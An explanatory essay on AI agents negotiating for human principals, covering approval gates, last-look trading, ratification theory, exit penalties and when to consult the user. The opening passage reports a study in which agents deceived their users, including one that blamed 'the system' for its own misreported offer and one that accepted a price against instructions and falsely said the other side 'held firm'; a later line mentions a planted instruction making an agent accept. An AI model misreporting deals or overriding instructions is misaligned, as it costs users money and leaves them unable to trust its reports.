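Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts to identify misconduct. On 20 runs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, it scored 0.84 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It was told to judge whether a behaviour occurred, not how serious it was, so the 14.3% includes minor slips.

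Such errors ended differently in two of the published transcripts. In the first, the counterparty offered two hats, but the agent told its user that the offer was two hats and a ball, and the user approved. The agent then noticed the mistake in its private reasoning, but told the user that "the system" was asking to confirm a different allocation. Because the harness attached the actual terms to the consent request, the user saw that the ball was missing and refused.

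In the second, two players were dividing $100. The user told its agent to counter at $42 and to accept the other side's demand for $43 only if the counter-offer failed. The agent accepted $43 immediately and reported that the other side had "held firm". This time the attached terms were correct and only the agent's account of the negotiation was false, so nothing alerted the user, who consented. The agent's shortcut cost the user a dollar at most, but a manager could lose far more in the same way.

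Letting the user read the agents' messages did not make the agents more honest. In checks on a subset of models, the rate of misconduct towards the user was 13.9% with access to the messages and 13.4% without. Removing the consent step reduced the rate to 4.3%, probably because the agent had one fewer occasion to describe the deal. The lower rate is hardly a reason to drop the step, since an agent that reports nothing leaves its user no better informed.

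Longer negotiations give an agent more chances to go wrong, so Pan and colleagues tested whether length explained the rise in misconduct towards the counterparty. Among 16,800 agents, those with a user were 2.9 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct. Adjusting for the number of turns reduced the gap to 2.0 points, so length explains about a third of the difference.

Having a passive user did not improve the payout, but agents still misled that user in 8.6% of runs, and the rate of misconduct towards the counterparty was 3.7%, above the 2.6% without a user. Opening guidance raised these rates only slightly, to 8.8% and 4.1%. On these figures, a principal who gives thorough instructions at the start and then mostly stays out of the way would get half the benefit with less of the misconduct. This makes it important to choose which questions are worth interrupting the principal for.

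Misconduct had no measurable relationship with payout, so a manager who judges agents by the prices they obtain would not discover which ones give false reports.

### People who negotiate for others

Pan and colleagues do not explain why a user's presence changes an agent's behaviour. Their study builds on decades of research on human negotiators who are accountable to the people they represent, including experiments by Klimoski and Ash (1974) and Ben-Yoav and Pruitt (1984). Ben-Yoav and Pruitt found that accountability lowered the two sides' joint gains when the negotiators did not expect to cooperate in future, and raised them when they did.

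The psychologist Tetlock notes that negotiators who expect to justify the result to the people they represent have more trouble reaching a compromise. O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, found that individuals became competitive when they were accountable to constituents. In teams, the pressure spread across the members, and each felt little responsibility for the outcome.

The deadline also matters. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* reports an experiment based on the game of chicken, in which holding firm succeeds if the other side yields but is disastrous if neither does. Time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves, but its effect was different when they had constituents to answer to.

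Like these human representatives, the language-model agents become tougher. The results are harder to compare, because Ben-Yoav and Pruitt looked at the two sides' combined gains, while Pan and colleagues report only the payout of the side with a user. The simulated users also coached their agents, whereas a constituency may only judge the outcome. The similar behaviour does not establish a common cause either. A human representative may fear looking weak to the people who sent them, and nothing in PRESENT shows that a language model responds to anything comparable.

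### What the other side learns from a pause

The counterparty's agent in PRESENT could not tell when a consultation took place, because the question went through a private channel and the game counted turns rather than minutes. In a live negotiation, a supplier can see when an agent that usually replies in seconds has been silent for 40 minutes.

Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, studied what such a delay reveals when the negotiators are people. People decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. Suppose a seller asks $30. A buyer who values the item at $35 gives up little by refusing and can do so at once, but a buyer who values it at $50 gives up a gain of $20 in the hope of a better offer and will hesitate. The slower refusal therefore suggests that the buyer would pay more.

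In the experiments, each buyer received a private value between 0 and 100, and the seller named a price. If the buyer refused, the seller could make one more offer, but this reduced both sides' gains from a deal by a fifth. In some rounds, the seller saw a message as soon as the buyer had decided. In others, the buyer's answer appeared only after a fixed 11 seconds, which hid how long the buyer had taken to decide.

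Buyers took longer to refuse an offer when refusing meant giving up more. Sellers who could see the delay asked for more after a slow refusal, both when the screen displayed the exact response time and when they had to watch for it themselves in the second half of a session. In those later rounds, sellers whose first offer had failed earned an average of 13.7 units when the timing was visible and 10.7 when it was hidden. Buyers sped up when they knew the seller could see their timing, but it still revealed something about what the deal was worth to them.

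Sellers who could watch the timing from the start of a session made little use of it in the first half, apparently because they did not pay attention to it. An AI counterparty can easily record the time of every message. In a survey by Konovalov and Krajbich, 44% of 179 people who bargain said they pay attention to how long the other person takes. Outside the laboratory, buyers and sellers on eBay also take hours longer to accept a poor offer or refuse a generous one, according to *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (2025).

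An agent's pauses could be easier to interpret than a person's because they may follow an exact rule. Suppose the buyer's agent consults the manager about every price in the ask-first band. It rejects $63 within seconds because that is above its $60 ceiling. When the supplier offers $59, the agent takes 40 minutes to send a counter-offer. The supplier can infer from the difference that the ceiling is somewhere between $59 and $63. A supplier that would have come down to $56 now has a reason to stay at $59, and if the deal closes there, the consultation has cost the buyer $3,000.

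A refused approval reveals even more. In PRESENT, the other agent could see when an agent had accepted an offer and its user had then declined it, which showed that the agent considered the terms good enough. Asking the user privately before accepting avoids revealing this.

Konovalov and Krajbich suggest that negotiators might conceal their response time or announce it in advance. Both are easy for software. The buyer's agent could send every reply exactly one hour after the supplier's message, whether or not it had consulted anyone, much as the experiment held every answer for 11 seconds. This would also hide a fast acceptance, from which a supplier can infer that it should have asked for more. The interval has to be long enough for the manager to answer almost every time, or the late replies will stand out. The slower pace also uses up time before the deadline. If an hour per round is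 too slow, the agent can add similar delays to some replies that it could have sent without consulting anyone, so that a delay no longer shows that the price has entered the ask-first band.

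## What does approval before the final accept protect, and who pays for it?

Suppose the supplier's agent has come down to $55 and the buyer's agent wants to accept. With an approval gate before the final accept, the purchasing manager sees the terms first and can refuse them.

Approval before the final accept can stop any mistake visible in the finished terms. If the agent miscalculates and is about to pay $61 a unit, above the $60 ceiling, a refusal saves the buyer $1,000. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, lists such irrational acceptances among the ways an agent can destroy value. Code that compares the price with the ceiling would also catch this error. A person is more useful when the contract contains a term the mandate doesn't cover, such as a two-year exclusivity clause, or when the price is fine but the component has the wrong connector.

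The gate also helps if the supplier has manipulated the agent. A planted instruction may cause the agent to accept, but the manager still has to agree.

A refusal can't take back a disclosed limit or an earlier concession, though. The supplier's opening price may also have influenced the manager. If the supplier opened at $63 and now offers $56, it seems to have conceded $7, so the manager may be pleased with the price even though the supplier would have taken $50.

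Approval has another limit, which Putnam (1988) describes in a study of international agreements that need approval at home. The people who ratify an agreement compare it with having no agreement, because any better one that the negotiators might have reached is not on offer. A manager who sees $56 and has no other supplier will therefore approve it, because the deal is worth $4,000 more than walking away. The gate protects the buyer's reservation value much better than the buyer's share of the surplus.

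The camper who approved 21 points in the test by Pan and colleagues was comparing the offer with having no deal, which was worth only 5. The user whose agent had wrongly promised two hats and a ball instead compared the real offer, worth 6 points, with the promised deal, worth 7. That user refused the real offer, although having no deal was worth 0 points, and told the agent to go ahead with the promised deal, which the other side had never offered.

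### A free option on the price

A manager who can refuse for any reason can also wait to see how the market moves. Suppose the two agents agree on $55 and the supplier promises to hold that price for 24 hours while the manager decides. By the end of the day, the market price is equally likely to be $57 or $53.

If the component costs $57 elsewhere, the manager confirms the order at $55 and saves $2 a unit. If it costs $53 elsewhere, the manager refuses and buys from someone else. The buyer's average gain is therefore ½ × $2 + ½ × $0 = $1 a unit, or $1,000 on the order. The supplier loses the same amount, because it sells at $55 when it could have got $57, and keeps the goods when they are worth only $53.

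In finance, the right to buy at a fixed price without an obligation to do so is a call option, and traders pay for it. Its value to the buyer here, before any fee, is:

value per unit = average of max(M − p, 0)

M is the market price when the hold ends and p is the agreed price. The table shows the buyer's gain per unit compared with buying at the market price on the second day. It assumes both sides can trade elsewhere at that price, so the supplier's gain is the negative of the buyer's.

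| Arrangement | Market rises to $57 | Market falls to $53 | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding deal at $55 | +$2 | −$2 | $0 |
| Buyer may refuse, price $55 | +$2 | $0 | +$1 |
| Buyer may refuse, price $56 | +$1 | $0 | +$0.50 |
| Either side may refuse, price $55 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A supplier that expects this can charge more, but raising the price to $56 recovers only half of its loss, because the buyer pays the extra dollar only when it confirms. A non-refundable fee of $1 a unit would cover the whole loss.

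The supplier could also shorten the hold. If hourly price changes are independent, the typical movement grows with the square root of the time. A movement of $2 in 24 hours then corresponds to about $0.41 in one hour, and the value of the option falls from $1 to about $0.20 a unit. But the buyer will lose the offer if its manager can't respond within the hour.

The supplier's remaining option is to add its own gate. In the example, the deal then never closes, because the supplier refuses if the price rises and the buyer refuses if it falls. The result is the same if the supplier can withdraw its offer while the manager is deciding. In practice, finding another partner takes some effort, so both sides would probably overlook small price changes.

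A 24-hour option is worth almost nothing for a component whose price rarely changes. It is also worthless if the manager checks only the specification and the contract terms. The supplier can't easily tell whether the manager will also consider the market, and may charge for the option anyway.

### Last look in currency trading

Currency dealers have long used a gate of this kind, called last look. A dealer streams prices to many clients, a client asks to trade at one of them, and the dealer then accepts or rejects the request. According to GFXC's *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021), from the committee behind the industry's code of conduct, the dealer should use last look only to confirm that the trade's details are in order and that there is enough credit for it, and to compare the quoted price with the current one.

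Suppose a client asks to buy euros at $1.1000, and the dealer tolerates a price movement of up to $0.0001. If the market has risen to $1.1003, the dealer would be selling too cheaply and rejects the trade. If the market has fallen to $1.0997, the client would be paying too much. A dealer with a symmetric check rejects this trade too, but one with an asymmetric check accepts it and either keeps the difference or passes on the better price.

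An asymmetric check in which the checking party keeps the difference works like the manager's free option on the components. With a symmetric check and a tolerance of $1, the manager would refuse the deal at both $57 and $53 and gain nothing from the hold.

Dealers defend last look as protection against faster traders, who can trade on a quote before the dealer has updated it. In the model in *Foreign Exchange Markets with Last Look* (2018), dealers who can reject such trades offer narrower spreads (the gap between their buying and selling prices). Narrower spreads give the fast traders more opportunities, but the dealers reject their trades more often, which leaves them worse off. When there is only one place to trade, competition keeps the dealers' expected profit at zero with or without last look. So the right to give final approval need not enrich the party that holds it, if competition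 forces that party to pass on its value through better prices.

An ordinary client gets a better quote that is less certain to result in a trade. If the dealer rejects the request, the client bears the risk that the next available price is worse.

GFXC therefore sets limits on the practice. Dealers should take no longer to decide than the checks require, and not invite requests merely to learn what clients want. They should disclose whether the price check is symmetric and how long the decision can take, and be able to give a reason for a rejection. They should not trade on a client's request before deciding on it, except under a disclosed arrangement in which the dealer first covers the trade in the market and passes the full amount on to the client.

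GFXC's *FX Global Code* gives an example of misuse that breaches that last condition. A client asks to sell a bank 50 million euros, and the bank sells the same amount in the market while it is considering the request. It then buys only 45 million from the client, buys the other 5 million in the market after the price has fallen, and keeps the profit. A purchasing manager could exploit a hold similarly by showing the supplier's $55 offer to a competing supplier and asking for $54.

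The *FX Global Code* (2024) imposes no legal obligations, but regulators pay attention to it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has warned dealers not to delay their decision to see whether prices move in their favour, according to FX News Group's *UK regulator warns firms about certain last look practices*. Clients find such delays hard to prove. e-Forex's *Does new last look guidance go far enough to allay FX market concerns* quotes a complaint that customers struggle to tell how much of the waiting time comes from the dealer rather than their own systems. GFXC suggests that clients look for indirect signs, such as rejections that take longer than acceptances.

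*Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making* (2026) reports that by 2026 dealers had cut the added waiting time to zero and decided on each request as soon as it arrived. It also notes that clients may leave after frequent rejections, which gives dealers a reason to reject less often even where nobody enforces the code.

A manager can't answer as fast as an automated price check, but the buyer could still adopt most of these rules. It could tell the supplier how long the hold can last and on what grounds the manager can refuse, with market movements excluded. The manager could then take a few hours to check the specification without the supplier having to charge for an option. Such a promise needs to be enforceable, because a manager who wants to escape a bad price can usually find something wrong with the specification.

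### Can the need for approval win a better price?

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argues that a negotiator can gain by needing someone else's approval. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who sends an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000. The directors cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows all this. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, the seller has to accept, because the agent cannot offer more.

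Putnam applies the idea to treaties. He calls the set of agreements that the people at home would ratify a win-set. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap, and a side with a small win-set can force the other to concede more. When the United States negotiated the Panama Canal Treaty, its secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

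In the component purchase, the buyer's win-set is every price up to $60 and the supplier's is every price from $50 up. If the supplier believes the manager will reject anything above $54, the range for a deal shrinks to $50–$54. If it believes the limit is $49, no price is acceptable to both sides and the talks fail.

An ordinary approval gate does not meet the conditions for this advantage. Schelling's directors were unavailable, but the buyer's agent can message the purchasing manager. If the agent says it cannot go above $54 without approval, the supplier's agent can tell it to ask for it. Schelling saw the same weakness in a buyer's bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer.

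The supplier must also believe that the manager would refuse. Putnam expects people to ratify more readily when a failed deal would hurt them more. A manager with a standing offer of $53 from another supplier might well reject $56, but a manager whose factory is about to run out of parts would not. The need for approval adds little to the buyer's bargaining power if the supplier knows about the shortage.

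A buyer's agent also has difficulty proving that its authority is limited. A supplier cannot inspect the buyer's mandate the way it could look up a legislature's public powers, and it has no reason to trust the agent's description. Pan and colleagues' agents often presented flexible preferences as fixed, and doing so had almost no relationship with their payouts.

The consent step seems to have added little in their test, since removing it left the payout gain almost unchanged. This was not a strong test of Schelling's theory, because the agents could consult their users on every turn, which his directors prevented.

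A buyer could come closer to Schelling's example by putting a $54 ceiling in code, proving this to the supplier and making it impossible to change before the deadline. A supplier with a $50 floor would probably give in. But if the floor is $55, the two sides lose a deal with a $5,000 surplus, which a phone call to the manager would have saved. They also lose the deal if the supplier has locked its own agent at $56.

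Needing approval can also make a negotiator less believable. Putnam describes an "involuntary defection", in which a negotiator means to keep a promise but the people at home reject it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price system of customs valuation, but Congress did not ratify the change. The other side may insist that the negotiator get enough freedom to negotiate from the people at home before the talks begin. If the manager has rejected several deals that a supplier had agreed with the buyer's agent, the supplier could likewise ask the agent to show its authority first, or hold back its best price until the manager joins the talks.

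### When several people must approve

Large purchases often need more than one signature. Suppose a contract must pass the buyer's finance, legal and engineering departments and two managers at the supplier. If each approves 90% of deals, and their decisions are independent, the share that survives is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

About 41% of the agreed deals fail, even though each approver rejects only one in ten. For 90% of the deals to go through, each approver would have to approve about 98%.

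Real decisions are unlikely to be independent. If all five approvers object to the same bad deals, 90% of deals still go through and four of the gates add only delay. If no two approvers ever object to the same deal, only 50% go through. The second pattern is a risk when each department is responsible for a different part of the contract.

Putnam also warns that when a negotiation covers several issues and each domestic group sets the position on the issue it cares most about, the resulting package is almost certain to be unacceptable abroad. In the Law of the Sea talks, for example, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. Similarly, a company's finance department could insist on 60 days to pay, its lawyers on unlimited liability and its engineers on extra testing. The supplier might accept any one of these at $55, but it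 would refuse all three together.

When an approver wants to change a term, the other parties have to review the agreement again. Putnam defines ratification as a vote for or against the identical agreement, so a change counts as a rejection unless all the other parties accept it. For example, if the engineers approve the contract on Monday and the lawyers add a testing requirement on Tuesday, the contract must go back to both the engineers and the supplier.

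Even so, a vote on a finished deal can save agreements that advance instructions would rule out. Consider a buying committee of 20 people and two possible contracts, one with fast delivery and one with a long warranty. This example adapts one of Putnam's:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Fast delivery | No deal | Long warranty |
| 9 | Long warranty | No deal | Fast delivery |
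| 2 | Long warranty | Fast delivery | No deal |

If the committee has to instruct its agent before the talks, the long warranty wins by 11 votes to 9. An agent told to accept nothing else must walk away from a supplier that can offer only fast delivery. But if the agent brings that offer back to the committee, 11 of the 20 members will vote for it, because the alternative is now no deal.

### Cancelling after the deal

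A principal can let the agent close deals and then cancel the bad ones, instead of checking every deal beforehand. The law gives buyers this right for some purchases. A consumer in the European Union who buys from a business online can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. The right does not cover goods made to the buyer's specifications or hotel bookings for fixed dates. It also does not protect companies, so the purchasing manager could not use it. In the United States, the federal Cooling-Off Rule allows three business days to cancel certain sales, such as those made at the buyer's home, but it excludes purchases made entirely online.

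A withdrawal right works well for an unwanted item because the consumer can recognise the mistake when the parcel arrives. It also gives the consumer a free option that lasts much longer than 24 hours. Few shoppers will return a kettle and order it again because the price has fallen by $3. An agent could check the price every day and do this automatically. If many agents did, sellers would have to recover the cost through higher prices.

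Where no such right exists, the buyer may have trouble getting its money back. *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protection as murky. Google's Agent Payments Protocol keeps records that can show what each participant saw, but according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), these records do not help a user whose agent has bought something without approval.

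### Paying a set price to leave

The contract can also let the parties leave after they have agreed. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, propose contracts for software agents that negotiate, in which either side may leave at any time by paying the other a penalty set in advance. With a penalty of zero, both sides can leave for free, while a very high penalty makes the contract binding in practice.

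In a version of the component deal, only the buyer may leave, at a penalty of $1 a unit. If the market falls to $53, the buyer leaves and pays $54 in total instead of $55. The buyer then loses $1 a unit against the market price when it falls and gains $2 when it rises, an average gain of $0.50, which is half the value of a free refusal. If the penalty were more than $2, the buyer would stay even after the price fell, and the option would be worth nothing.

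So far, the penalty has only moved money between the two sides. An exit creates value when the goods become more useful to someone else. Suppose the buyer agrees to pay $55 a unit, then loses its main customer and can use the components only as spares, worth $30 each. The supplier's cost is $50, and another company would pay $53. If the buyer must go through with the purchase, it loses $25 a unit and the supplier gains $5. If the buyer can leave for a penalty of $4 a unit, it loses only the penalty, and the supplier gains $7, with $4 from the penalty and $3 from the new sale. Both are better off than under a binding contract.

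The parties could have listed such events in a contingency contract, which changes their obligations if a particular event happens. But Sandholm and Lesser argue that the parties cannot foresee everything, that the number of combinations of events grows quickly, and that one side may lie about an event only it can observe. With a set penalty, the buyer doesn't need to prove that it has lost a customer.

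Penalties have a strategic problem of their own, because each side may wait for the other to leave first and pay. Suppose the buyer can now get the components for $53, the penalty is $1 for either side, and the buyer thinks there is a 40% chance that the supplier will leave. Leaving at once costs the buyer $54. If it waits and the supplier leaves, it pays $53 elsewhere and collects the $1 penalty, for a net cost of $52. Otherwise it has to pay the original $55. The average cost of waiting is:

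0.4 × $52 + 0.6 × $55 = $53.80

The buyer therefore stays, and if the supplier reasons the same way, they may keep a contract that both would have been willing to pay to escape. Sandholm and Lesser prove that contracts with exit penalties can still raise both sides' expected payoffs and make possible deals that neither side would risk under full commitment. In their model, the two sides' outside offers are independent, which fits the loss of a customer better than a change in the market price that affects both sides.

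Penalties set in advance for leaving a deal could also reduce checking. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that an agent could bid from a rough calculation and do the detailed one only if it wins. A purchasing manager could likewise review a deal after the agent closes it, while the penalty is still low. The penalty can rise over time, so that leaving costs little before the supplier has ordered materials and much more once production has started.

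### When it is cheaper to reverse a deal

The choice between approval and cancellation depends on how often a deal needs reversing and what the reversal costs. If the chance of a bad deal is b, the cost of undoing one is R, and the cost of checking a deal beforehand is c, cancellation is cheaper when:

b × R < c

Suppose one household purchase in 50 is wrong and returning it costs $20. Returns then cost an average of $0.40 a purchase, so human approval of each order is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. If one component order in 50 is wrong and the penalty for withdrawing from it is $4,000, the average is $80 an order, and half an hour of the manager's time could well be cheaper.

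This comparison assumes that a person would catch every bad deal at the approval step, which is optimistic. It also assumes that someone would notice bad deals in time to cancel them. A wrong connector is obvious when the box arrives, but the manager may never find out that the supplier would have sold for $51.

Some deals are expensive or impossible to reverse. A supplier that has cut metal to the buyer's drawings cannot sell the parts to anyone else, and a fraudulent seller may have disappeared with the payment. The buyer may have turned down a second supplier that has since sold its stock. If the agent sent a passport number or a confidential drawing to close the deal, a refund will not make that information private again.

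## When is a question worth the interruption?

Checking every price with the purchasing manager would protect the buyer but use up the time the agent was supposed to save. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, consultation raised payouts by 13.7% on average, but that figure did not account for the simulated user's time. A real manager has other work to do, and researchers call the disruption to that work user burden, or bother cost.

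An agent should ask when the answer is worth more than the interruption. Suppose the supplier wants $56 for each of the 1,000 units and the buyer's agent is stuck at $54. The agent thinks that if it holds out, there is a 25% chance that the supplier gives in and a 75% chance that the talks fail. Holding out is then worth 0.25 × $6,000 = $1,500 on average, while a deal at $56 is worth $4,000. If the manager has an 80% chance of approving $56, and the agent would hold out after a refusal, the question is worth:

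0.8 × ($4,000 − $1,500) = $2,000

That easily covers the cost of ten minutes of the manager's time. For an order of 10 units, the same question is worth $20, which is probably less than those ten minutes cost.

When the agent asks matters as much as the size of the order. Asking the manager about $59 in round 2 was worth nothing, because the supplier's price was still falling and the agent would have made a counter-offer whatever the manager thought.

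### Which deal to ask about first

The choice is harder when several deals are possible and the agent is unsure what each is worth to its principal. In *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, Baarslag and Gerding (2015) give the agent a range of likely values for each deal, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a set cost, the agent can ask about one deal and learn its exact value, then ask about another or go back to bargaining. It may propose or accept only deals it has asked about, because an unknown deal could be worse than none.

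Baarslag and Gerding solve this with a result from Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize, and pays a fee to open each one. The searcher can stop at any time but keeps only the best prize found. There are soon too many possible plans to compare, but Weitzman proved that one number for each box is enough to find the best plan.

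To find that number, imagine that the searcher already has a certain reward of z and can open one box at a cost of c. If the prize x is larger than z, opening the box gains x − z. If not, the searcher keeps z and gains nothing. The box's index is the value of z at which the average gain equals the cost:

average of max(x − z, 0) = c

A searcher should open the box only if they have less than z in hand. The full rule is to open boxes in descending order of index and stop once the best prize found so far exceeds every remaining index. In a negotiation, opening a box means asking the principal about a deal.

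The counterparty may also refuse. Baarslag and Gerding therefore replace the value of a deal with the value of proposing it:

value of proposing = p × u + (1 − p) × a

Here u is what the deal is worth to the principal, p is the chance that the counterparty accepts, and a is what the agent expects to get if the counterparty refuses.

### A worked example

In Baarslag and Gerding's example, an agent is buying software for Alice and the deadline is close. Ending without a deal is worth 0.2 to her, and each question the agent asks her takes 0.2 off the value of the outcome. The supplier has proposed offers 1 and 2, so the agent can accept either. It could also propose offer 3, which the supplier has a 50% chance of accepting. Within each range, all values are equally likely.

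| Offer | Value to Alice | Value of accepting or proposing it | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.325 |

Offer 1 has a chance of 1 − z of being worth more than z, and when it is, the average excess is (1 − z)/2. The index therefore solves:

(1 − z)² ÷ 2 = 0.2, so z = 1 − √0.4 ≈ 0.37

Offer 2 is worth 0.5 on average and never less than 0.4. Its index z solves 0.5 − z = 0.2, so z is 0.30. Proposing offer 3 is worth at least 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 and at most 0.55. The average is 0.525, or 0.325 after subtracting the cost of 0.2.

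The agent asks about offer 1 first and never asks about offer 2, although the two have the same average value and offer 1 could be worse than no deal. If Alice values offer 1 above 0.325, the agent accepts it. Otherwise the agent asks about offer 3 and proposes it whatever she answers, since doing so is worth at least 0.50.

After subtracting the cost of the questions, this plan is worth about 0.353 to Alice on average. Starting with offer 3 would give 0.325, and starting with offer 2 would give 0.30. The riskiest offer comes first because a good answer ends the search, while a bad one loses her only the cost of asking. Weitzman gives a similar example from industrial research. If a company could develop only one of two technologies, the first would be worth 55.5 and the second 19.7. If it can try both, starting with the second is still slightly better (56.3 against 55.9), because the second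 has a 20% chance of a success so large that the company wouldn't need the first.

Alice would do even better if the agent could act without asking. Proposing offer 3 with no questions is worth 0.525 on average. The ban on unasked deals protects her from offer 1, which has a 20% chance of being worse than no deal, but offers 2 and 3 are always better than no deal. A mandate that lets the agent make such deals alone would spare her the questions but make the best plan harder to compute. According to *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (2025), the search problem becomes NP-hard when the searcher may take a box unopened, so finding an exact solution can take too long for large problems, although good approximations exist.

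Baarslag and Gerding tested the index rule in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible deals each, running every scenario ten times. Ending without a deal was worth 0.25, and the cost of a question ranged from 0 to 1. For costs between 0.1 and 0.7, the rule earned more than asking about random deals, asking about all of them, or asking about the deal with the highest average value after costs. When questions were free, it earned the same as asking about every deal. At a cost of about 0.65, the agent stopped asking and ended the negotiation without a deal.

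The researchers drew the user's true preferences from the same distributions they gave these agents, so the agents' beliefs were right on average. A real agent would lack that advantage. If it has misjudged Alice, it may ask about the wrong offer first.

### Questions with a yes-or-no answer

A manager can easily say whether $56 with two weeks' delivery is acceptable, but would find it harder to rate that offer 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mohammad and Nakadai (2019) argue in *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation* that finding an exact value takes too much of the user's time. For example, locating the value within a range of 0.01 by repeatedly halving the scale takes seven yes-or-no questions.

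In *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag and Kaisers (2017) let the agent ask the user for less information. Their example is an agent that trades energy with a neighbour. Suppose deal x is worth 0.7 to the user, and deal y could be worth anything from 0.5 to 1. The agent can propose one deal, then the other if the neighbour refuses. It would propose y first because y is worth 0.75 on average.

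The agent can ask, "Is y worth more than 0.75?" If the user says yes, the agent still starts with y. If the user says no, the average value of y falls to 0.625 and the agent should start with x, which is worth 0.075 more. The order matters only if the neighbour would accept either deal. If the chance of acceptance is 80% for each, the question is worth:

0.5 × 0.075 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.024

If the loss from interrupting is smaller than that, the agent should ask. If x were worth only 0.6, the agent would start with y after either answer, so the question would be worthless.

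Baarslag and Kaisers tested this method in three scenarios with a limit of ten rounds and 258 possible questions. At every question cost, it earned more than agents that chose whichever question came closest to halving their uncertainty. A question can reveal a lot about the principal without helping the deal. The method also earned significantly more than asking nothing, as long as a question cost less than 6% of the best possible outcome. But it looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only together with a second one.

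In Mohammad and Nakadai's version, the agent also chooses the cut-off, such as the 0.75 above, instead of picking from a fixed list. Across ten scenarios with up to 1,001 possible deals, this earned slightly more than either earlier method, but in further tests the calculation took over a thousand times longer than the index rule.

All three methods need probabilities. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model supplies them. The model estimates how likely each of the user's possible goals is, considers the possible answers to a question, and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

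One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing an illness, worth 10. When each question deducted 0.05 points, the method scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative. When the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored zero. The models' probabilities were less accurate for illnesses than for animals, which may have led them to overestimate how much their questions would help.

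### What the calculations leave out

Weitzman's rule assumes that the cost of each question doesn't depend on the questions before it. But a fifth message in an hour is likely to annoy a manager more than the first, and people tend to tune out repeated prompts. Three questions in one message, however, may cost little more than one. Baarslag and Gerding suggest counting recent interruptions in the cost, but their proof would then no longer apply. Timing also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments by Adamczyk and Bailey in which an interruption's effect on people's work depended on when it came.

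In contract negotiations, an answer about one possible deal usually helps the agent evaluate the others, but the rule also assumes that it doesn't. Suppose the supplier offers four weeks' delivery at $55 a unit, two weeks at $56 or one week at $57.50. If the manager says that each week saved is worth $0.80 a unit, the agent can rank all three offers. The two-week offer is best, because it saves two weeks, worth $1.60 a unit, for an extra $1.

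*Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) explains that Weitzman's rule can miss the best plan when values are linked like this. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) proves that, when the searcher minimises costs, the rule stays within a fixed factor of the best plan that sets the order of the boxes in advance. A searcher who changes the order in response to each prize can do better than that plan. The more practical lesson for a negotiating agent is to ask about the trade-off between price and delivery before asking about particular packages.

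The simulated users also answered truthfully and without mistakes. If the user in the energy example gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, a "no" would lower the average value of y only to 0.65, and the question would be worth 0.016 instead of 0.024. An agent that misdescribes the offer causes a similar loss, because the manager's answer, even if correct, applies to a different deal.

Finally, Baarslag and Gerding's agent gets its answers at once, but Weitzman's original formula includes delay, as a discount on later rewards. He notes that the discount can also represent the chance that an accident ends the search and destroys every reward, which fits the case of a supplier who leaves while the agent is waiting. If each question carried a 10% risk of losing the supplier, the index of offer 1 would fall from 0.37 to about 0.31.

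### Necessary and unnecessary questions

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) measures how well language models choose their questions when they book flights, hotels, plumbers and other services for a user. The model has the user's instructions, a record of past preferences and 12 personal details. It sees six options on a scripted platform and can ask a simulated user questions.

Liu counts a question as necessary only when the user's preference is still open, the service needs a personal detail that the user wants to approve, or the price is above the user's approval threshold. To succeed, the agent must make the right booking, share only what the service needs, stay within its authority and report truthfully.

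| Agent | Success | Unnecessary questions per task | Necessary questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful program | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Program that always asks | 100% | 2.12 | 100% |
| Program that never asks | 51% | 0 | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 82% | 0.03 | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 0.17 | 70% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 33% | 2.44 | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 28% | 0.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 12% | 2.84 | 23% |

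GLM-4.7-Flash asked more unnecessary questions than the program that always asks, yet it missed a third of the necessary ones. Across the 17 open-weight models, those that succeeded more often tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions (rank correlation −0.67). Part of this correlation comes from very small models that get stuck and repeat themselves, and without the two worst repeaters it is −0.61.

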